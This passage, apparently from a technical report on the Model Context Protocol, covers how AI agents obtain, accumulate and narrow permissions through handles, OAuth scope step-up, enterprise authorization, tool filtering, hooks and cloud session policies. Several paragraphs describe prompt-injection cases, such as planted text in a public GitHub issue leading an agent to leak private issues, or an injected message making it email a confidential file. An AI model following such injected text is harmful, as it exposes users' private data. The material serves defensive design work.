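His replacement is an ordinary identifier, called a handle. A `create_basket` tool returns one, and the model passes it as an argument whenever it adds an item or checks out. The agent in the example can then give all its subagents the same basket handle and let each create its own browser. Handles require no new protocol feature. Services such as GitHub already work this way when a tool creates a pull request and later calls refer to it by number.

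To estimate how much software the change would break, Alexander had a language model classify a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers. Of these, 90.0% did not refer to session IDs in their own code, and 2.5% stored application data under them. Most of the rest contained only setup code that developers could delete or that an updated library would replace. The change probably required little work for most published servers, but the sample excludes the private servers that companies run for their customers, which may depend on sessions more often.

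Handles create a security problem that was less visible with session IDs. They appear in the conversation, so they end up in chat logs and in the prompts given to subagents. Alexander recommends that a server with logins check on every call whether the user may use the handle. Knowing the handle is then not enough, just as knowing the address of a private online document does not let a stranger open it. A server without logins can check only the handle, so anyone who holds it can use the basket. This makes the handle an object-capability in the sense of the first section. Alexander advises making such handles long, random and short-lived. He points out that session IDs were not safe either, because the official Python library accepted them without checking that the same user had created the session.

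The model must also carry handles forward correctly. Alexander says current models do this reliably with file paths and web addresses, though he cites no measurements. He thinks it is harder in a long conversation that the host shortens to save space, because the host may discard the part containing the handle.

### What a tool list can still depend on

Under the older revisions, a server could give each session its own tool list and change it during the session. A database server might offer only a `connect_database` tool at first, then add `query` and `list_tables` once the model had connected. The July 2026 revision forbids tool lists that vary by connection or change as a side effect of a request. The database server now has to list all its tools from the start. `query` takes a connection handle as an argument, and a call without a valid handle fails with a message telling the model to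 connect first.

Alexander states that a server may still list different tools for different users or scopes, because the client sends a credential with each request and the server does not need to remember anything about the connection. A flight server could list only `searchFlights` for a token that covers searching, and add a booking tool for a token that also covers payments. The list can also change when the operator installs a new version of the server or when a user's subscription or granted scopes change. A client that obtains wider scopes partway through a job may therefore see more tools when it next requests the list.

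This means a server can apply least privilege by basing its tool list on what a token permits, but not on the stage of the conversation. A server that used to reveal its deletion tool only after several harmless steps must now list it from the start or list it only for a particular credential. The host or a gateway can still show the model a shorter list for one workflow, because the rule covers only what the server returns.

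Leaving a tool off the list does not prevent a client from calling it. Clients can send `tools/call` without requesting the list, and a tool's name is easy to guess or find in documentation. The server still has to check the token when the call arrives.

### When old and new software meet

A client or server that supports both methods works with a counterpart that supports either one. The connection fails if one side supports only the handshake and the other supports only the new method. If the client is the older side, it has no way to discover the new method. The server should list the revisions it supports in its error message, which may be the only explanation the user sees.

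A client that supports both old and new servers must work out which kind it has reached. If the server runs locally and communicates over standard input and output, the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) recommends sending `server/discover` first. A normal reply or error -32022 means the server is new. After that error, the client should choose from the listed revisions. Any other error, or no reply within a reasonable time, means the server is old, and the client falls back to `initialize`. Over HTTP, the client can send a normal request in the new form and, if the server refuses it, check the response for an error that only a new server would send.

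The probe is useful even for clients that support only the new method. Some old servers never check whether a handshake has taken place and would run a `tools/call` under the old rules. They would probably ignore the declarations in `_meta`, so the client could wrongly believe it had restricted the server to certain features. The probe makes the connection fail before any tool runs.

The official TypeScript, Python, Go and C# libraries for building clients and servers supported the new revision on the day it was released, but they do not all use it by default. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* page for the TypeScript library, a client still opens with the old handshake unless the developer chooses otherwise. The protocol's page of the same name for the Python library describes the opposite default, in which the client sends a probe first and falls back to the handshake.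 An application can therefore use the newest library and still negotiate under the 2025 rules.

The TypeScript documentation describes practical problems with probing a server. Some old local servers never reply to an unexpected first message, so the client waits for the full time limit before it falls back. Others, including servers built with the official Rust library, exit when they receive one, so the TypeScript client runs its probe on a disposable copy of the server. A host can save the result and skip the probe next time, but a saved result can go out of date. If it wrongly identifies a server as new, the first request fails visibly. If the server has since been upgraded and still accepts the handshake, the connection works and nobody notices that it is using the old rules.

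### What declarations can and can't limit

Leaving out a capability does restrict a server in the case of sampling, which lets the server send its own prompt for the client to run through a language model. Sampling can cost the user money and gives the server's author another way to influence a model's output. A server may not use sampling with a client that has not declared it, under either the old rules or the new ones. A hostile server could break the rule and send the prompt anyway, so the protection depends on the client refusing to run it. A host that doesn't need sampling loses nothing by leaving it out, particularly now that MCP has deprecated the feature.

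Declaring fewer features can remove a safeguard without reducing the agent's permissions. Supabase, which hosts databases, says in the release announcement that elicitation will let its tools ask for confirmation before they create a project that costs money or run a query that deletes data. If the client has not declared elicitation, a server that requires confirmation must refuse the call, but a server that treats it as optional could delete the data without asking.

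A client that declares no capabilities can still call every tool its token allows. The Python library has a mode in which the client assumes the new revision and exchanges no information with the server beforehand. The client then has no record of the server's capabilities, but its tool calls still work. A server that declares `"tools": {}` might offer a single weather lookup or a tool that runs any command on the machine.

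The `roots` capability lets a client give a server a list of folders to work in, but the list doesn't restrict which files the server can open. A local server runs as a program on the user's computer, so the operating system controls its file access. If the user's account can read the whole disk and nothing else confines the server, the server can still read folders that aren't on the list.

MCP also has no way to verify what either side declares about itself. According to the specification, clients and servers report their own names and versions, and software should not use these for security decisions. A server can call itself GitHub without any connection to the company. This warning covers only names and versions, but clients and servers also declare their own capabilities. A client might declare support for elicitation and then answer the server's questions automatically, and the server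 would record a confirmation that no person had given.

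## How does an agent obtain permissions, and how do they grow?

At a remote MCP server that uses authorization, a client's permissions come from an access token. Declaring a feature does not give the client permission to open a file. The client usually obtains a token after the server refuses a request, and gains broader permissions after later refusals. Over a long job, an agent can go from one scope to many without anyone having decided that it should hold them all at once.

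Many servers never use this procedure. It is optional, and the Model Context Protocol's rules for it apply to servers reached over HTTP. A local server instead uses a credential from its environment. Whoever created that credential set its permissions at the time, and the agent has no standard way to request more.

### From the first refusal to a token

Suppose a host connects to an office server that stores files and sends email. The client's first tool call carries no token, so the server refuses it:

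```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="files:read",
  resource_metadata="https://office.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

The `scope` value is a hint about what to request. The web address leads to a file that lists at least one authorization server that can issue tokens for the office server. If the refusal omits the address, the client looks for the file at standard locations on the office server's site. The client then fetches a second file from the authorization server, which gives the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens.

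The authorization server must also identify the client program requesting access. If the client and server have already agreed on an ID, the client uses that. Otherwise, the preferred method is a Client ID Metadata Document, in which the client's ID is a web address where its developer publishes the program's name and permitted return addresses. Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecated the older method, dynamic client registration, which led to the most common flaws in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The older method remains available for authorization servers that don't support a newer one.

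Next, the client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The request contains the scopes, the address of the MCP server that will receive the token, and a value derived from a secret the client has just generated. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a code, and the client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. Someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the secret. This safeguard is called PKCE, and a client must stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.

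PKCE does not stop an attacker who runs an authorization server. One MCP client may use many authorization servers, and the attacker can try to make it send their server a code that an honest server issued. The client would send its secret along with the code. The July 2026 revision therefore requires the client to record which authorization server it is using before it opens the browser, and to compare that record with the issuer's name in the reply. Authorization servers should include their name but don't yet have to, and the check gives no protection when an honest server omits it.

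The office server must check that it is the token's intended recipient, or audience, and must not pass the token on. If it relies on another company's storage service, it needs a separate token for that service. If it forwarded the agent's token instead, the storage service might mistake the agent's request for one of the office server's own, and the storage service's logs could attribute the request to the wrong program. Audience checks limit where a token works but not how much it permits there.

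A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that connects clients to another company's service can also accidentally let an attacker bypass the consent step. The protocol's security guidance describes an attack on a server that uses a single client ID for all its requests to the other company. After a user approves that ID once, the other company's authorization server leaves a cookie in the browser so that it can skip the consent screen next time. An attacker then registers a malicious client with the MCP server and sends the user a link. Because of the cookie, no consent screen appears, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to the user's account. Like Hardy's compiler, the MCP server uses authority it received from one party to serve another. The guidance requires these servers to obtain the user's consent separately for each client before forwarding anyone to the other company.

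### Which scopes to request first

The same guidance recommends starting with a few low-risk scopes for discovering tools and reading basic data. Its example is a single scope, `mcp:tools-basic`. The server should ask for more only when the agent first attempts a privileged operation, and it should not return its full catalogue of scopes. For each increase, it should log the scopes that the client requested and those it received. Starting small limits the damage from a stolen token and makes users less likely to abandon a consent screen because it lists too many scopes.

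The guidance warns developers against using wildcard scopes such as `full-access`, bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts, and changing what a scope covers without giving it a new version. If `files:read` covered one folder when the user approved it and is later expanded to the whole disk, the label in the token stays the same even though the user never agreed to the wider access.

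The client can start with narrow permissions if the server's first refusal indicates which scopes are needed. Otherwise, the client requests every scope in the server's `scopes_supported` metadata list. If the server publishes no such list, the client omits scopes from its request and lets the authorization server choose.

Requesting every scope seems to contradict the instruction, on the same page of the specification, to request only necessary ones. The argument for it is that an MCP client has to work with servers its developer has never seen, so it usually can't judge whether a scope such as `ledger:reconcile` matters to the user's request. Requesting every scope lets the authorization server and the user settle the permissions during consent. Model Context Protocol (2025) included this argument in the specification itself. The July 2026 specification keeps the fallback, but the argument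 now appears in the security guidance instead.

Both revisions also describe `scopes_supported` as the minimal set needed for basic functions. If every developer followed that description, the fallback would do little harm. But the name suggests a list of everything the server supports, and the guidance lists publishing all possible scopes there as a common mistake. The defence also depends on the user being able to judge the scopes better than the client can. Someone who wants one file summarised and sees a dozen unfamiliar labels has little basis for rejecting any of them, even if the screen allows it. Server developers can avoid the problem by putting a short `scope` value in the first refusal.

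### When the first token is not enough

The office server's hint was `files:read`, and the agent now tries to save a file. The server refuses again, this time with a different code:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="files:write"
```

This challenge starts step-up authorization, after which the client should retry the call a few times at most. A client acting on its own behalf, with no user to ask, may give up instead. If the operation needs several scopes, the server should name them all at once so that the user doesn't have to return to the consent screen for each missing scope.

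Servers can choose which scopes to include in a challenge. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents describe three strategies for this. The meaning of these strategies has changed since the November 2025 revision, which expected servers to repeat scopes the client already held.

| Strategy | November 2025 | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Scopes newly required for the operation, plus existing ones if it requires them | Only the scopes the operation requires |
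| Recommended | Newly required scopes plus relevant existing ones | Required scopes plus related ones that are often used together |
| Extended | Newly required and existing scopes, plus related ones | Required and related scopes, plus any others the client may soon need |

The minimum strategy is now the closest to least privilege. The recommended strategy grants some unneeded permissions to reduce interruptions. The extended strategy is hard to reconcile with the warning against bundling permissions to avoid later prompts, because almost any permission could count as one the client may need soon.

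The older definitions made servers partly responsible for preserving a client's earlier permissions. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally, who works at WunderGraph, describes what happened when a server left that task to the client. WunderGraph's Cosmo product turns a company's data interface into MCP tools. Its server required `employees:read` for a tool that looked up employees and `employees:write` for a tool that updated an employee's mood. The test client was an official example from the TypeScript library.

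The client looked up the employees and then tried the update. The server refused and named `employees:write` as the required scope. The client replaced its token with one that had only that scope, so the next lookup failed. It then obtained a token with only `employees:read`, and the next update failed. The browser opened new authorization pages in an endless loop.

The immediate cause was a line of code that replaced the stored scopes with the new ones instead of adding to them. But the specification called for clients to treat a challenge's scopes as authoritative without explaining whether those were the complete set to request. The server had followed RFC 6750, the standard for bearer tokens, under which the `scope` value describes the scopes required for the requested resource. Soormally argued that the server has the information about what each operation requires, while only the client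 needs to track the scopes it has accumulated. As a temporary measure, WunderGraph added a setting that makes its server repeat the client's existing scopes.

He asked the protocol's maintainers to state that a challenge covers only the current operation, that clients should add its scopes to those they already have, and that "authoritative" does not mean complete. The July 2026 revision includes all three points. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the clarification as SEP-2350, a numbered proposal for changing the protocol. A client now combines the scopes it requested before with those in the new challenge. The Agentic AI Foundation connects the rule to long agent jobs, which may span several systems and need further permissions as new information arrives. The draft of the protocol's next revision keeps the same wording.

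A client can also fail to offer step-up. In February 2026 a user of the code editor Cursor filed a bug report, *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), about a tool that needed a write scope. The editor reported the refusal but offered no way to approve the scope, so the user had to log out completely and repeat the consent process. This is one report about one version, but clients like this give server developers a reason to request broad scopes at the start.

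### Why the requested set never shrinks

Let S(k) be the set of scopes that a client has requested before its k-th challenge, and let C(k) be the set of scopes in that challenge. The union rule is then

S(k+1) = S(k) ∪ C(k).

Suppose the office agent does three tasks in a row. It reads a report, which needs `files:read`, saves a new file, which needs `files:write`, and sends an unrelated email, which needs `mail:send`. The client begins with no scopes, so S(0) is empty, and the hint in the first refusal is C(0).

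| Task | Challenge C(k) | Requested set S(k+1) | Scopes the task doesn't need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a report | `files:read` | `files:read` | None |
| Save a file | `files:write` | `files:read`, `files:write` | `files:read` |
| Send an email | `mail:send` | `files:read`, `files:write`, `mail:send` | `files:read`, `files:write` |

Each step takes a union, so S(k) is always a subset of S(k+1). After n challenges, the requested set is C(0) ∪ C(1) ∪ … ∪ C(n−1), whatever order the tasks came in. The rule never removes a scope when a task ends. Every challenge in the example followed the minimum strategy, yet the agent sent its email with two scopes it didn't need. If the server had added a scope to one challenge because it might be useful later, that scope would also have stayed in every later request.

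The combination of permissions an agent holds can matter more than the number. An agent needs both `files:read` and `mail:send` to open a file and email it to someone. If it has both, injected text in a message can cause it to find a confidential file and send it to an outsider, even though the user approved each scope for a separate, harmless task.

The TypeScript client used to request only the scopes named in the latest challenge, so S(k+1) = C(k). This keeps every token small, but a job that alternates between reading and writing triggers a new authorization at every switch. Under the union rule, each challenge for a missing scope adds at least one scope to the set. If the authorization server grants everything the client requests, the number of challenges can't exceed the number of scopes the MCP server uses. MCP lets permissions grow in order to limit interruptions in this way.

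The limit doesn't hold if the user or the authorization server refuses a scope. Suppose the client requests `mail:send` and doesn't get it. The next attempt to send an email produces the same challenge, but `mail:send` is already in the requested set, so S(k+1) equals S(k) and the client would repeat the same request. Clients should therefore limit their retries and remember recent refusals. A similar loop could occur if a server demanded `read` from a client whose token already carried `admin`, in a system where `admin` includes `read`. Servers must account for such hierarchies before they refuse a call.

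### What can keep the permissions small

S(k) is the set of scopes the client requests, but the authorization server may issue a token with only some of them. An MCP server should accept the reduced token for whatever it covers. For example, a company might let its agents read and write files but never send email. Its authorization server could then leave `mail:send` out of every token, regardless of which scopes the client had accumulated.

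A scope that the user declines may be requested again later, though. In the step-up procedure, clients start from the scopes they previously *requested*, but another passage in the same specification refers to scopes previously *granted*. If a client starts from the requested scopes, a scope that the user declined on Monday returns in the request on Tuesday, when the agent needs something else, whereas a client that starts from the granted scopes leaves it out until an operation needs it again. A client developer who wants to respect the user's decision should start from the granted scopes.

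Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens, which are less valuable if stolen. But an agent's permissions can outlast any single access token, because the server can also issue a refresh token, which the client exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, without asking the user again. The Model Context Protocol's proposal on refresh tokens notes that a malicious client could claim to support them to gain long-lived access, and it lets authorization servers apply further checks, such as a list of approved domains. An MCP server doesn't need the client to hold a refresh token, so it should not ask for one in its scope hints.

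To make permissions shrink, a host has to end each grant when the job ends. It could keep a separate token and set of requested scopes for each workflow, and discard both, along with any refresh token, when the workflow finishes. In the office example, the email workflow would start with no scopes and obtain only `mail:send`. This comes close to Zhang and colleagues' rule, described in the first section, that an agent should lose extra rights once the action is complete.

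MCP does not define a workflow or specify when clients should start a new set of permissions. The union rule is a recommendation meant to preserve permissions that other operations need, so keeping separate sets for unrelated jobs seems consistent with its purpose. If two workflows both read files, however, the user may have to approve that access twice. Separation works only if the host attaches the right token to each call. If the host mistakenly uses a broad token stored from an earlier job, the narrow token does not limit what that call can do.

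### Learning a tool's scopes in advance

The core protocol has no standard field for the scopes each tool requires, which makes it harder for a host to plan a workflow's permissions. The `scopes_supported` field lists scopes for the whole server without linking them to tools. The client learns which scopes a particular call needs when the server refuses the call and returns a challenge, which may include scopes that aren't in `scopes_supported`.

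The server often already has a record of which scopes each tool requires. Cosmo's operators can list the scopes for each tool, or the software can derive them from labels on the data fields the tool uses. Okta's *Scope-based tool loading* describes a similar mapping, which Okta's server uses to hide tools that the token doesn't cover. Publishing such a mapping would not cover every case, because the required scopes may depend on a call's arguments. For example, saving to a private folder and saving to a shared one could use the same tool but require different scopes.

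The Model Context Protocol (MCP) index of proposals has no title about scopes for individual tools, but it shows only accepted and final proposals, so a draft may exist. Work on OAuth outside MCP has concentrated on making refusals more informative. *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto* (Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way for a server to tell a client in more detail what its token lacks. The client would still find this out only after the server refused its request. That version of the draft expired in January 2026.

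Discovering required scopes through refused calls is safe in one respect, because a call that the server rejects should change nothing, but it is awkward for an agent that works unattended. If the sixth step of an overnight job needs a new scope, the agent stops there until the user returns. The user also can't review all the permissions before the job begins. A developer who knows the server can write the mapping from calls to scopes by hand, but has to update it whenever the server changes.

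### When an employer grants the permissions

Under the standard procedure, each employee in a large company must approve every server. Administrators can't apply one policy, and an employee may connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows* (Parecki, 2025) proposed moving the decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to log in to work applications. This led to an MCP extension called enterprise-managed authorization, which InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reported as stable in July.

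Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the exchange. The employee logs in to the host through the identity provider, and the client keeps the proof of that login. When the client needs access to an MCP server, it sends the proof to the identity provider, which checks the company's policy on groups, roles and other conditions. If the policy allows access, the identity provider returns a signed statement called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant). The client presents the ID-JAG to the MCP server's authorization server and receives an ordinary access token. The employee sees no consent screen for that server.

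The authorization server must check that the statement is genuine and meant for it. Under Anthropic's instructions for connecting to Claude, the server confirms that the issuer is the one registered for that customer, verifies the signature with the issuer's keys, and checks the intended recipient, the client and the expiry time. It then uses the scope and resource information in the statement to decide what the employee may do.

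Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. According to the Model Context Protocol's announcement, Claude and Visual Studio Code support it as clients, and the servers that support it include Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Supabase. The client and the server must both opt in. The extension's documentation still shows the client declaring support in the old `initialize` message. A client on the July 2026 revision would declare it in its requests instead.

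Central control lets administrators enforce a company-wide limit and remove a departing employee's access in one place. The documentation describes this removal as immediate. But the identity provider is not involved in individual tool calls, so a token the client already holds would probably keep working until it expired, unless the MCP server or its authorization server performed a further check.

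The extension doesn't match permissions to tasks, because a company's policy usually follows a person's role. An accountant may need payroll, invoices and email over a month, while an agent checking one invoice needs far less. The announcement promotes connecting every approved server at first login. This saves employees a lot of work, but it also means the agent starts each job with access to servers it may not need for that job. To keep the agent within its task, the administrator would have to define narrower scopes for agents than for employees, or the host would have to withhold some connections.

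### Asking for more permission or for a fresh login

Some actions call for proof that the user is present, even when the token already permits them. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool named `delete_production_database`. The user granted the `admin:write` scope three hours earlier, so the token is valid and sufficient. The server has no standard way to require the user to log in again before it deletes the database.

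Step-up authorization, which obtains more permission, is easily confused with step-up authentication, which asks the user to prove their identity again or more strongly. OAuth has a separate standard for step-up authentication, RFC 9470, under which the server refuses the request with code 401 and the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. The server can also specify how recent the login must be or what method it must use. *Step-up authentication with OAuth and OpenID Connect* shows an application specifying the method to require multi-factor login before the user enters a high-risk area.

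MCP has not adopted RFC 9470, as WorkOS points out and the specification's list of standards confirms. Using the 403 challenge instead would make matters worse, because the client would respond by requesting wider scopes, and the agent could gain permissions just when it was doubtful that anyone was watching. The lack of RFC 9470 matters more for agents than for ordinary websites because an agent can work for days after a single login.

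For now, WorkOS recommends that the server pause the call and send the user to a web page to approve it. MCP supports this through a form of elicitation that opens a link outside the client. The server must check that the person who opens the link is the user whose token started the call, so that an attacker can't trick someone else into approving it. The approval should also apply only to the call's exact arguments and work only once. Otherwise, an agent could get approval to delete a test database and use it to delete the real one.

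WorkOS sells login software that performs this kind of check, so it stands to gain from the recommendation, but the design doesn't depend on its product. Each server's developer has to build the approval page and decide how recent a login must be. The user's client must also support this form of elicitation. If it doesn't, the safe course is for the server to refuse the deletion.

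## How can one workflow be limited to the tools and data it needs?

A company's access policy is usually based on an employee's role, and a server's tool list includes whatever its developer built, so someone has to narrow both to fit a single workflow. Otherwise, access tends to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only reads data. When the job later expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, the team grants a wider role than the fixes require instead of designing a new one.

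A hypothetical agent triages issues for one public repository, `acme/webshop`. It lists new issues, reads them, adds labels such as "bug" and sometimes posts a comment asking for details. Its host connects to GitHub's server with 50 tools, a chat server with 25 and a calendar server with 15. The job needs four of these 90 tools and one of the 40 repositories the user's account can reach. The developer can narrow the agent's access at five levels.

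| Level | Example for the triage agent | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools the model can see | Show four issue tools | Host, gateway or server |
| Tools the agent may call at this step | Allow no changes while it reads an issue | Host |
| Arguments the call may contain | Accept only `acme/webshop` | Host, gateway, server or the service behind it |
| Data the call returns | Leave out comments by strangers | Server |
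| Access a subagent inherits | Let a helper search code but not edit it | Host |

A limit affects only the requests that pass through the software enforcing it. Someone who steals the agent's token can bypass the host, and can also bypass the gateway if the server accepts direct connections.

### Which tools the model can see

GitHub's MCP server groups its tools into toolsets. A user who chooses none gets five by default: context, repositories, issues, pull requests and users, according to the documentation for version 1.4.0 (GitHub, 2026). A separate GitHub help page lists only three defaults, so a developer who wants particular toolsets should name them.

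Toolsets can still be too broad. GitHub (2025) found from usage data that some of the most popular tools belonged to different toolsets. Someone who needed only `get_file_contents` and `pull_request_read` had to load 27 tools to get both. GitHub therefore let users select individual tools, with a command-line option on the local server and the `X-MCP-Tools` header on the remote one. The local server won't start if the option contains a misspelled tool name, so the mistake can't silently widen the agent's access.

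The over-privilege ratio measures the effect of such choices. Let G be the set of tools granted to the agent and N the set its task needs, all of which are in G. The ratio is the share of granted tools that the task doesn't need:

R = |G \ N| / |G|.

For the triage agent, N contains `list_issues`, `issue_read`, `issue_write` and `add_issue_comment`, which are real tools on GitHub's server. The issues toolset has eight tools in version 1.4.0. The other totals are invented.

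| Configuration | Granted | Unneeded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three servers | 90 | 86 | 95.6% |
| GitHub's server only | 50 | 46 | 92.0% |
| Issues toolset only | 8 | 4 | 50.0% |
| Four named tools | 4 | 0 | 0% |

Disconnecting the chat and calendar servers removes 40 tools but barely changes the ratio. The ratio also weights every tool equally, so removing a tool that reads the calendar counts as much as removing one that deletes files. It works best for comparing configurations of the same agent.

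The host can apply the same limit itself. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a short file defines an agent and names its permitted tools, as Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains. The user can run a whole session under such a definition or start the agent as a helper. A definition for the triage agent might begin:

```yaml
name: issue-triage
description: Labels new issues in acme/webshop
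tools: mcp__github__list_issues, mcp__github__issue_read,
  mcp__github__issue_write, mcp__github__add_issue_comment
```

A company that wants to choose the tools itself, rather than leave the choice to users, can do so in a gateway. Zuplo's gateway, for example, publishes a hand-picked subset of a server's tools at each address, according to *RBAC Isn't Enough for AI Agents* (nate, 2026), a post on the company's blog. The triage agent would connect to an address that offers four tools, and another team's agent would connect to a different address. By contrast, the `X-MCP-Tools` header is part of the client's configuration. It keeps the model from choosing an irrelevant tool, but someone who steals the token can send requests without the header.

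### Why the server must also refuse the call

Leaving a tool off the server's list offers little protection unless the server also checks each call, because a client can still call a tool that isn't listed.

Okta's server hides the tools that a token doesn't cover and returns an error if a call lacks the required scope. The scope check also matters for visible tools, because the server can only hide a whole tool. For example, `okta_user_management` can both read and change user accounts, under separate scopes. A token with only the read scope would presumably still make the tool visible, so the server has to reject calls that make changes.

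The software company Progress uses one table of scopes both to list tools and to check calls, which keeps the two consistent. If an administrator maps `list_all_tags` to the scope `schema.read`, clients without that scope can neither see the tool nor run it. A `default` entry sets the scope for unlisted tools, which protects a tool that someone adds later and forgets to configure. If a client lacks the scope for a call, the server returns code 401 instead of the 403 that MCP prescribes, so a client that looks only at the code might start a new login instead of requesting the missing scope.

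GitHub's server hides tools only for some types of credential. GitHub (2026) says that with a classic personal access token, the server looks up the token's scopes at startup and hides the tools they don't cover. With a fine-grained token, it shows every tool and relies on GitHub's API to refuse unauthorized calls. With OAuth on the remote server, it uses step-up authorization.

A developer who judges an agent's permissions by its tool list could therefore choose the wrong token. All four triage tools require the classic scope `repo`, but so do `delete_file`, `push_files` and `create_repository`, so filtering by scope can't separate them. The `repo` scope also covers every repository the user can reach. A fine-grained token can be limited to `acme/webshop`, with permission to change issues but not files, but the model still receives the full tool list. The triage developer should use the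 fine-grained token to restrict access and select the four tools by name to shorten the list.

Refusing calls without hiding the tools is secure, but the model may waste turns on calls that can't succeed. Yang and colleagues also found that failed calls made models more likely to try a stronger tool. Hiding tools reduces the number of failed calls.

Lists that differ between users also complicate caching. Model Context Protocol recommends a fixed order so that clients can reuse a stored copy. Since July 2026, it has also required each list to include a `cacheScope` field, set to `public` or `private`, which determines whether shared intermediaries may store the list. A server that tailors its list should choose `private`. Otherwise, a gateway could give one user another user's list. That would reveal tool names but wouldn't grant access if the server still checked every call.

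### Labels such as `readOnlyHint`

An MCP server can attach labels called annotations to its tools. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool as changing nothing, `destructiveHint` as making changes that may destroy something, `idempotentHint` as safe to call again with the same arguments, and `openWorldHint` as dealing with outside parties. These labels are the server author's claims, and the protocol does not enforce them. A server can mark a tool read-only and still delete the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

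By default, a host should assume that an unlabelled tool can make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with external entities. Because these defaults are cautious, a false label helps an attacker mainly by removing a precaution. For example, if a host runs read-only tools without asking the user, a malicious server can avoid the confirmation prompt by labelling its deletion tool `readOnlyHint: true`.

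Annotations are more useful when the same company runs the host and the server. The host could then skip confirmation for tools labelled read-only, or block tools that contact outsiders once a session has read private data. Few products had done either by March 2026. Model Context Protocol reports that no MCP client let users filter tools by annotation, and that most clients trusted a server simply because it was installed.

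In GitHub's read-only mode, the server doesn't load its write tools, even if the user requests one by name. About 17% of users enable the mode. It restricts only calls through that server, not requests sent directly to GitHub with the same token. The triage agent can't use this mode because it has to add labels and comments.

### Which tools may run at each step

The triage agent needs `issue_write` for its job but not while it is reading an issue. A host can withhold the tool until the agent reaches a step that requires it. The server can't do this because, under MCP's July 2026 rules, it can't change its tool list as a conversation progresses.

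In a plan-then-execute agent, a model called the planner writes a complete list of steps before the agent reads any outside data, and a separate component, the executor, carries them out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that the surrounding software give the executor only the tool for its current step. The planner may need no tools at all. In the paper's example, the agent calculates a total cost and then emails the result. During the calculation, the executor has the calculator but no email tool, so injected text can't make it send a message.

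An attacker can still corrupt the data that passes between steps. Suppose the plan is to find a company report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the web page can't add a step, but can put a fraudulent link in the text that the agent sends. The triage agent has a similar weakness, because it has already read the issue by the time it receives `issue_write`, and its choice of label depends on what the issue's author wrote.

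Some jobs need a powerful tool only occasionally. For these, Microsoft recommends a minimal permanent role, with temporary permissions that expire when the workflow ends. The expiry has to be automatic, since people rarely go back to remove temporary access. Microsoft also suggests separate roles for collecting evidence and making changes, and further approval for actions such as deleting or exporting data.

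### Which arguments a call may contain

With four named tools, the triage agent has an over-privilege ratio of zero. But the model fills in the repository owner and name that each tool takes as arguments. If the token covers all 40 repositories, the agent has 4 × 40 = 160 combinations of tool and repository, and its task needs four. Counting combinations instead of tools gives a ratio of 156/160, or 97.5%.

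That excess allows a smaller version of the attack Invariant Labs demonstrated. An outsider could plant instructions in a public issue, and the agent could then use `issue_read` to read a private repository's issues and `add_issue_comment` to publish what it found. The agent would have no tool for reading files, but private issues can contain customers' names, unfixed security flaws and product plans.

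Even the count of combinations misses some excess. `issue_write` can create an issue, rewrite its title and text, reassign it or close it, whereas the agent only needs to change labels. A sufficient rule for the triage agent would be:

```text
Allow the call only if
  owner is "acme" and repo is "webshop"
  and, when the tool is issue_write,
    method is "update"
    and the call changes no field except labels
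```

GitHub can enforce the repository part of this rule on every request made with a fine-grained token. The token's permission to edit issues is broader than the rule about labels, so the host or a gateway has to enforce that rule.

Claude Code can limit a workflow with a hook, a script that runs before a tool call and receives its arguments. If the script exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the call. Anthropic's example is a database agent that may only read. The agent can run any shell command, and the script searches each command for words such as `INSERT`, `UPDATE` and `DELETE`. This catches ordinary database changes, but it would also block a harmless search for records containing the word "delete" and allow a shell command that erases a file. A read-only database account protects the database more reliably, because the database itself rejects every change.

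Hooks can also fail without blocking anything. If the script isn't executable on macOS or Linux, the hook fails and the command still runs. Claude Code also skips the hooks in a project's subagent file until the user marks its folder as trusted, but still runs the subagent. A developer should test a hook with a call it ought to block.

On Amazon's cloud, the developer can put the limits in the credential. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, with a session policy that restricts each one to the current task. For example, an agent's role might allow access to every customer's invoices, while the session policy allows access only to the folder of the customer who asked a question. The session policy can restrict the role's permissions but can't add to them. The cloud service checks the policy when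 the request arrives, so the limit applies even if injected text has taken control of the model.

AWS recommends conditions that make a stolen credential less useful, such as accepting requests only from the company's network or during certain hours. It also recommends a permission boundary, which limits the role's permissions even if someone later gives it a broader policy. Without one, an agent that can edit access policies might expand its own permissions.

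Amazon's AgentCore Gateway runs under a single role, which needs every permission required by the services behind it. The shared gateway therefore has more authority than any one workflow needs, so the developer has to restrict access to each service separately. AWS also warns against expanding an agent's permissions whenever it gets an access error, because the agent may have had no reason to make the refused call.

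### How much data a call returns

A permitted call can still return more data than the task needs, or text that an attacker wrote. GitHub's server has a lockdown mode that addresses the second problem. In public repositories, it checks whether an item's author has push access, which is permission to change the code. If the author doesn't, the server leaves out their comments and reviews, and returns an error if the agent requests an issue or pull request they opened. The mode doesn't affect private repositories.

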